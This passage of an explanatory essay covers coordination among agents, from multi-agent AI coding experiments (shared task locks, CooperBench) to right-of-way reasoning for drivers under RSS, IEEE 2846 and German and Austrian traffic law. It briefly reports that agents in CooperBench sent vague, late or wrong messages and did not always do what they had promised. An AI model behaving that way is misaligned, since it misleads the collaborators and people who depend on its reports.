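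The agents had no other way to communicate, though they left notes and progress files in the project. In about two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. All claims went through one shared store, which determined who had claimed a task first, so the agents did not need synchronised or logical clocks.

Without locks, the agents would often have chosen the same task. If 16 agents each chose at random from 100 tasks, each would have a 14% chance of choosing the same task as another. The actual risk was probably higher, because Carlini reports that agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem. An obvious choice helps two people trying to meet in Paris, who need to pick the same place, but it hinders agents that need to pick different tasks.

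The method broke down when the agents began to compile the core of Linux, which was effectively one huge task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. More discussion might have reduced the overwriting, but it would not have created separate tasks for the 16 agents. Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the files with an existing compiler and a random selection with the new one. The agents then ran into different bugs and could work separately again.

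Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, also reported in January 2026 that its agents held locks for too long or failed to release them. Twenty agents sometimes got only as much done as two or three would have, because most were waiting. The first-come rule decides which agent gets a lock but doesn't limit how long the agent keeps it. A time limit would help, and it would be safer here than at a crossing, where another car could hit a stalled one whose permission had expired. If a file lock expires too early, two agents may duplicate some work or have to reconcile their changes.

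In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua and colleagues gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent doing both jobs. Exchanging messages reduced conflicting edits but did not make the pairs more successful overall. Many messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents did not always do what they had promised. A lock file conveys much less than a conversation, but it is hard to misunderstand, and the shared store automatically rejects a second claim.

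Talking is even harder when agents bring incompatible rules. Huang and colleagues asked three agents with different cultural values to plan a festival together. For example, one wanted a big performance at midday, while another insisted on silence then. After each of ten rounds, a fourth agent summarised their positions and scored their progress towards agreement from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as success.

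When the fourth agent only summarised, one of three runs passed a score of 8 but did not stay there, and the other two remained near 5. When the agent also suggested compromises, such as moving the performance, all three runs passed 8 and mostly stayed between 9 and 10. The proposals seem to have raised the scores. They may have given the agents one plan to agree on, much as players in the battle of the sexes game coordinated far better when only one of them could speak.

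The evidence is thin, with only three runs of each kind. The fourth agent also scored the agreements it had helped create, so its scores may have been too high.

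## How should an agent weigh a rule against a signal that contradicts it?

A signal contradicts the rule when a driver with priority waves another driver through, or when a driver who should wait starts to move. The other driver can treat the rule as a starting estimate of what the first driver will do, and the signal as evidence that changes it.

Suppose B has priority, and drivers with priority go 95% of the time. The odds that B will wait are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If B waves A through, the new odds depend on the wave's likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier such a gesture is from a driver who will wait than from one who will go. A multiplies the old odds by this ratio. The reliance threshold of 11/13 corresponds to odds of 5.5 to 1, so A should go only if

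ratio × 1/19 > 5.5, that is, if the ratio is above 104.5.

A driver who will wait must therefore be about 105 times as likely to wave as one who will go. If drivers with priority go only 70% of the time, the odds that the driver will wait start at 3 to 7, and a ratio of about 13 is enough.

Now suppose A has priority and expects B to yield 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. A then sees B's car creep over the line. A should wait if the odds fall below 5.5 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of just over 19/5.5, or about 3.5. The rule is equally reliable in both cases, but the signal must be about thirty times stronger to justify going without priority than to justify waiting with it.

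The cost of a crash explains the difference. Going when B goes too costs A 11, while waiting when B also waits costs only 2. The table shows how the required ratios change with the cost of a crash, when 95% of drivers follow the rule:

| Cost of a crash | Odds A needs before going | Ratio that justifies going without priority | Ratio that justifies waiting despite priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 19 | 19 |
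| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 105 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 50.5 to 1 | 960 | None needed: A should already wait |

Some collision-warning software takes a similar approach. Casimiro and colleagues describe an earlier method for give-way junctions that models each car without priority as either following the convention or not, to detect unexpected behaviour.

### When is a wave strong enough?

Suppose 40% of drivers who mean to let A go wave, and 1% of drivers who mean to go make a gesture that looks the same, perhaps to thank someone. A wave is then 40 times as likely from a driver who means to let A go as from one who means to go, but that ratio is too low to act on when 95% of drivers with priority go.

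If B has also stopped, A has more evidence. Suppose 90% of drivers who mean to let A go first would stop, compared with 10% of those who mean to go first themselves, which gives a ratio of 9. If the two signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 360, and A can be 95% sure that B will wait.

But the two signals may not be independent. B may have stopped for a pedestrian and waved at her, intending to drive on once she has crossed. Suppose this explains half of the misleading gestures. Then 0.5% of drivers who mean to go both stop and wave, instead of 0.1%. The combined ratio falls to 72, and A can be only 79% sure, so A should wait. An agent has to check whether one cause could have produced both signals before it multiplies their ratios.

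### Drivers who exploit caution

An agent that gives way at every hint of danger encourages others to give such hints. Suppose 70% of drivers who would go whatever A did creep over the line first, but only 10% of those who would yield do so. Creeping then has a likelihood ratio of 7. If B creeps, A can be only 73% sure that B will yield, and should wait. Once other drivers notice that A waits, those who would have yielded can gain 1 at little risk by creeping forward too, then going if A stops and staying back if A doesn't.

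Such bluffing weakens the signal it depends on. If more than about 20% of the drivers who would yield start to creep, the ratio falls below 3.5, and A should go despite the creeping. However, A has to know how common bluffing is, and will sometimes be wrong to assume a bluff.

A could stand firm to build a reputation. At 73% confidence, the average payoff is −1.23 for going and 0.27 for waiting, so standing firm lowers A's payoff by 1.5. This is worthwhile only if it stops at least two later drivers from taking A's turn, since each would reduce A's payoff by 1. A private driver rarely meets the same people again. A company whose cars all look and behave alike has more to gain from a reputation, but it would have to accept a 27% chance of a crash in such an encounter.

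Sanctions can deter bluffing without that risk. A driverless car's cameras could supply the evidence, but if enforcement were rare, the fines would have to be very large to work, as with false claims of urgency.

It is usually better for A to slow down and learn more. At 73% confidence, knowing for certain what B would do is worth 1.46 more than waiting, so A can accept some delay to find out. A should not stop completely, because B may take that as permission to go.

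Pruekprasert and colleagues similarly combined firmness with caution in their simulated cars. A car that believed it had the highest priority ignored the others until one came dangerously close, while cars with lower priority reacted at a greater distance. A bluff from far away therefore had no direct effect on such a car, although another car that kept advancing could still make it yield.

### Signals that change the rule

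When a police officer waves A through, the officer changes who has priority rather than providing evidence about what B already intended to do. A should therefore predict B's behavior from how often drivers obey an officer who tells them to stop, instead of how often drivers with priority go.

Germany's road traffic regulations, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), rank the possible sources of priority. Each overrides those below it:

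1. A police officer's signals and instructions
2. Traffic lights
3. Traffic signs
4. The general rule that traffic from the right goes first

The crew of the Tupolev at Überlingen had no equally clear ranking for their two conflicting instructions.

Even a genuine officer's signal does not guarantee that the way is clear, because B may not have seen it. Under the German regulations, neither an officer's signal nor a green light releases drivers from their duty of care. They also keep a stop instruction in force after the officer lowers the outstretched arm, as long as the officer keeps the same basic stance. This helps drivers who can still see the officer, but not a car that has lost sight of one, as in the collision that led to Waymo's hand-signal recall.

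A driver who waves someone through has much less authority than an officer, because the driver can give up only their own turn. A car that grants a request in Casimiro and colleagues' negotiation scheme can likewise give up only its own turn.

### Is the officer real?

Suppose B has priority and someone in a reflective vest waves A across. If the person is a traffic officer, B has been told to stop and will wait 98% of the time. If not, B will ignore the person and wait only 5% of the time. For A to be 11/13 sure that B will wait, A must be at least 86% sure that the person is an officer.

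Now suppose A has priority and the same person tells A to stop. If the person is a real officer, they are also letting B across, so A loses 11 by driving on. If the person is an impostor and B yields 95% of the time as usual, A loses only 1.35 by stopping. A should therefore stop if there is more than an 11% chance that the officer is real. In general, an agent should require good evidence that a signal is genuine before obeying "go", but very little before obeying "stop".

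An impostor can still coordinate traffic if everyone obeys, like the bystander in Schelling's example who starts directing cars when the lights fail. The greatest danger arises when one car accepts the signal and another doesn't, so a uniform that all drivers recognise can be more useful than a proof of identity that only one car can check.

If driverless cars obeyed every "stop", anyone could hold one up by raising a hand. A prank that would barely delay one car could block a street if many cars responded the same way. A car could stop first, then look for further evidence, such as whether other drivers are obeying.

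The Swiss traffic signals ordinance, in an extract published by the cantonal police force Kantonspolizei Thurgau, requires drivers to obey signals from certain people, including staff at roadworks and level crossings, and private traffic wardens who are marked as such. Private wardens need a police permit. Drivers must also obey anyone else who signals to avert danger or sort out a difficult traffic situation. This lets a passer-by direct cars around a crash, but drivers then have to judge the person's purpose as well as their clothing.

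Laws against imitation help keep official signals believable. The German regulations ban objects that could be confused with traffic signs wherever they could affect traffic. Emergency crews may use a blue light and siren together only when great urgency is needed, for example to save lives or pursue a fleeing suspect. Such limits keep the likelihood ratio high by making the signal rare when there is no emergency. A cryptographic key can also make radio messages more believable by showing who sent them, but it can't show whether the sender is right or whether B received the message.

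### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers have also tried to define precisely what a driverless car may expect of others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They point out that no car can rule out every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS instead aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

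1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. "Right-of-way is given, not taken."
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

At a crossing, the distance between two cars is safe if the car without priority could still stop before reaching the other car's path. The calculation assumes that this car accelerates as hard as the model allows during its response time and then brakes at only a set minimum rate. If *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the greatest acceleration and *b* the minimum braking, it needs a distance of

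*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*).

With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that second and braking of 4 m/s² afterwards, a car on a side road at 36 km/h needs 29 metres to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. If the car gets closer than 29 metres to the main road at that speed, its driver has 1 second to respond and must then brake. Until then, a car on the main road may drive normally. If the side-road driver fails to brake, the main-road car must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking the RSS rules towards anyone else.

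In RSS, A therefore stops relying on B when B visibly fails to do something the model requires, however likely that failure was beforehand. If all road users follow the model, no collisions occur. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, notes that the safety proof for each driving scenario assumes the other vehicles act responsibly. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that calculates where other road users could go, excluding behaviour that would make them solely to blame for a crash.

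The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" means that priority does not entitle a driver to hit someone. If a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, or a pedestrian steps out against a red light, a driver with a green light must brake if there is room to stop. A driver who is too close to stop is not responsible under RSS for the collision.

None of the formulas includes a courtesy wave, although the slogan sounds as if it were about one. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) criticises RSS for not stating explicitly what right of way is or when it passes from one driver to another. In RSS, what matters is that B has stopped. With the values above, a stationary car that starts to accelerate and then brakes moves only 1.5 metres. If B is further than that from A's path, A can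 pull out in front of B, whether or not B waves.

A must apply the same test to cars in every other lane. If B's car blocks A's view, the fourth rule requires A to take care, so A must still check for a hidden car despite the wave.

### What is it reasonable to assume?

RSS depends on assumptions about how hard others might brake or accelerate. If it assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, cars would have to keep a very long distance, and traffic could not flow normally. The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

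The standard describes common driving situations and lists the quantities for which designers must assume limits, such as other road users' speed, braking and response time. The choice of limits can greatly affect how cautiously a car must drive. The overview cites studies of pedestrians that give an average walking speed of 1.5 metres per second at one type of crossing and a maximum running speed of 12.4 metres per second, about that of an Olympic sprinter. A pedestrian three metres from a car's path would reach it in two seconds at the walking speed and in about a quarter of a second at the running speed. A car that always allowed for the running speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

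In the standard's scenario for junctions with a clear view, other road users "may violate or give up the right of way". Both possibilities matter for the courtesy wave, because B may really be giving up priority but another driver may not stop. A separate scenario covers junctions where something blocks the view, including another vehicle, so designers also have to consider a car hidden behind B's. But the standard's basic assumptions are limits on movement, and they do not determine how much a wave should count as evidence.

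A companion guide from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose values for the assumptions and update them as a situation develops. A designer could use likelihood ratios for this, for example by assuming a longer response time for a driver who is looking at a phone.

### The principle of trust

Under the principle of trust in German traffic law, road users who behave properly may generally rely on others to do the same, but they must stop when there are signs of trouble. Universität Bonn's *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz* describes the same change in criminal law more generally. People may assume that others will not misuse their actions to commit crimes, but they have a duty to distrust once there are indications to the contrary. It adds that nobody can specify in general which indications are enough.

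Austrian courts apply a similar principle. In OGH (1969), the Supreme Court held that drivers may trust someone who is still off the carriageway to give way, even when that person's vehicle visibly starts to move. This makes sense if many drivers who mean to wait also roll up to the edge of the road. If 60% of them do, and everyone who pulls out does too, the movement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Seeing it would lower a driver's confidence that the other will wait from 95% to 92%.

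By contrast, OGH (1972) denies the principle's protection to anyone who could have seen another person's wrong or suspicious behaviour in time to react but did nothing. OGH (1962) adds that in case of doubt, road users should always assume the situation is dangerous. The crossing game supports this advice, since going wrongly is worse than waiting wrongly. In another case, OGH (1972), the court held that a driver who ignores the priority of a visible vehicle cannot use the principle to argue that there would have been no need to wait if the other driver had obeyed the rules.

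German law makes it easier for a driver with priority to see when to stop trusting the other driver to yield. A driver who must give way has to show early that they will do so through how they drive, especially by keeping to a moderate speed. A ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, summarised by DGUV, the umbrella body for statutory accident insurance, repeats this duty in a case where someone drove into the side of a bus that had priority. If a car that should yield is still at full speed near the junction, the driver with priority has the same reason for doubt as the officer of a stand-on vessel when the other ship fails to turn.

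Trust has limits even without such a sign. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help. These people may be less likely to follow the rule, and a crash would often harm them more. The last row of the earlier table shows why this matters, since even 95% confidence is not enough to go when a crash carries a loss of 100.

The German regulations also come close to addressing the courtesy wave. Drivers with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires it, but others may rely on a driver giving way only once they have reached an understanding with that driver. A wave that A just happens to see may not be enough. If A points at the road and B nods, A can tell that B wasn't waving at a pedestrian.

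That understanding applies only to B. A must still be able to see that no other driver with priority will be endangered or substantially held up. If B's car blocks the view, A may edge forward carefully until A can see the road.

### Where the approaches agree and differ

All of these approaches let drivers ignore remote possibilities, because nobody could drive otherwise. Under RSS, German law and the crossing game, a driver with priority should not insist on it when another driver is clearly going ahead.

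The crossing game, RSS and IEEE 2846 differ on how much a poor record of compliance matters. Under the crossing game, a cyclist should wait at the Swedish bicycle crossings where 30% of drivers failed to yield. Under RSS, the cyclist can ride on normally until a driver fails to brake when required. Under IEEE 2846, designers would have to consider the violation, since 30% is a measurable rate.

RSS and German law also differ over how much a driver may inconvenience someone with priority. RSS lets a car without priority enter a junction if the car with priority can stop in time. With the values used above, a driver could pull out when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 47 metres away. German law would probably forbid this, because the other driver would have to brake sharply and so would be substantially held up.

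The most fundamental difference is that RSS and the principle of trust help determine who is responsible for a crash, while the payoffs in the crossing game depend only on what happens to each driver. A car that follows RSS can still be hit by a driver who fails to yield if the car has no safe way to evade, and its payoff would then be −10 even though it was not to blame.
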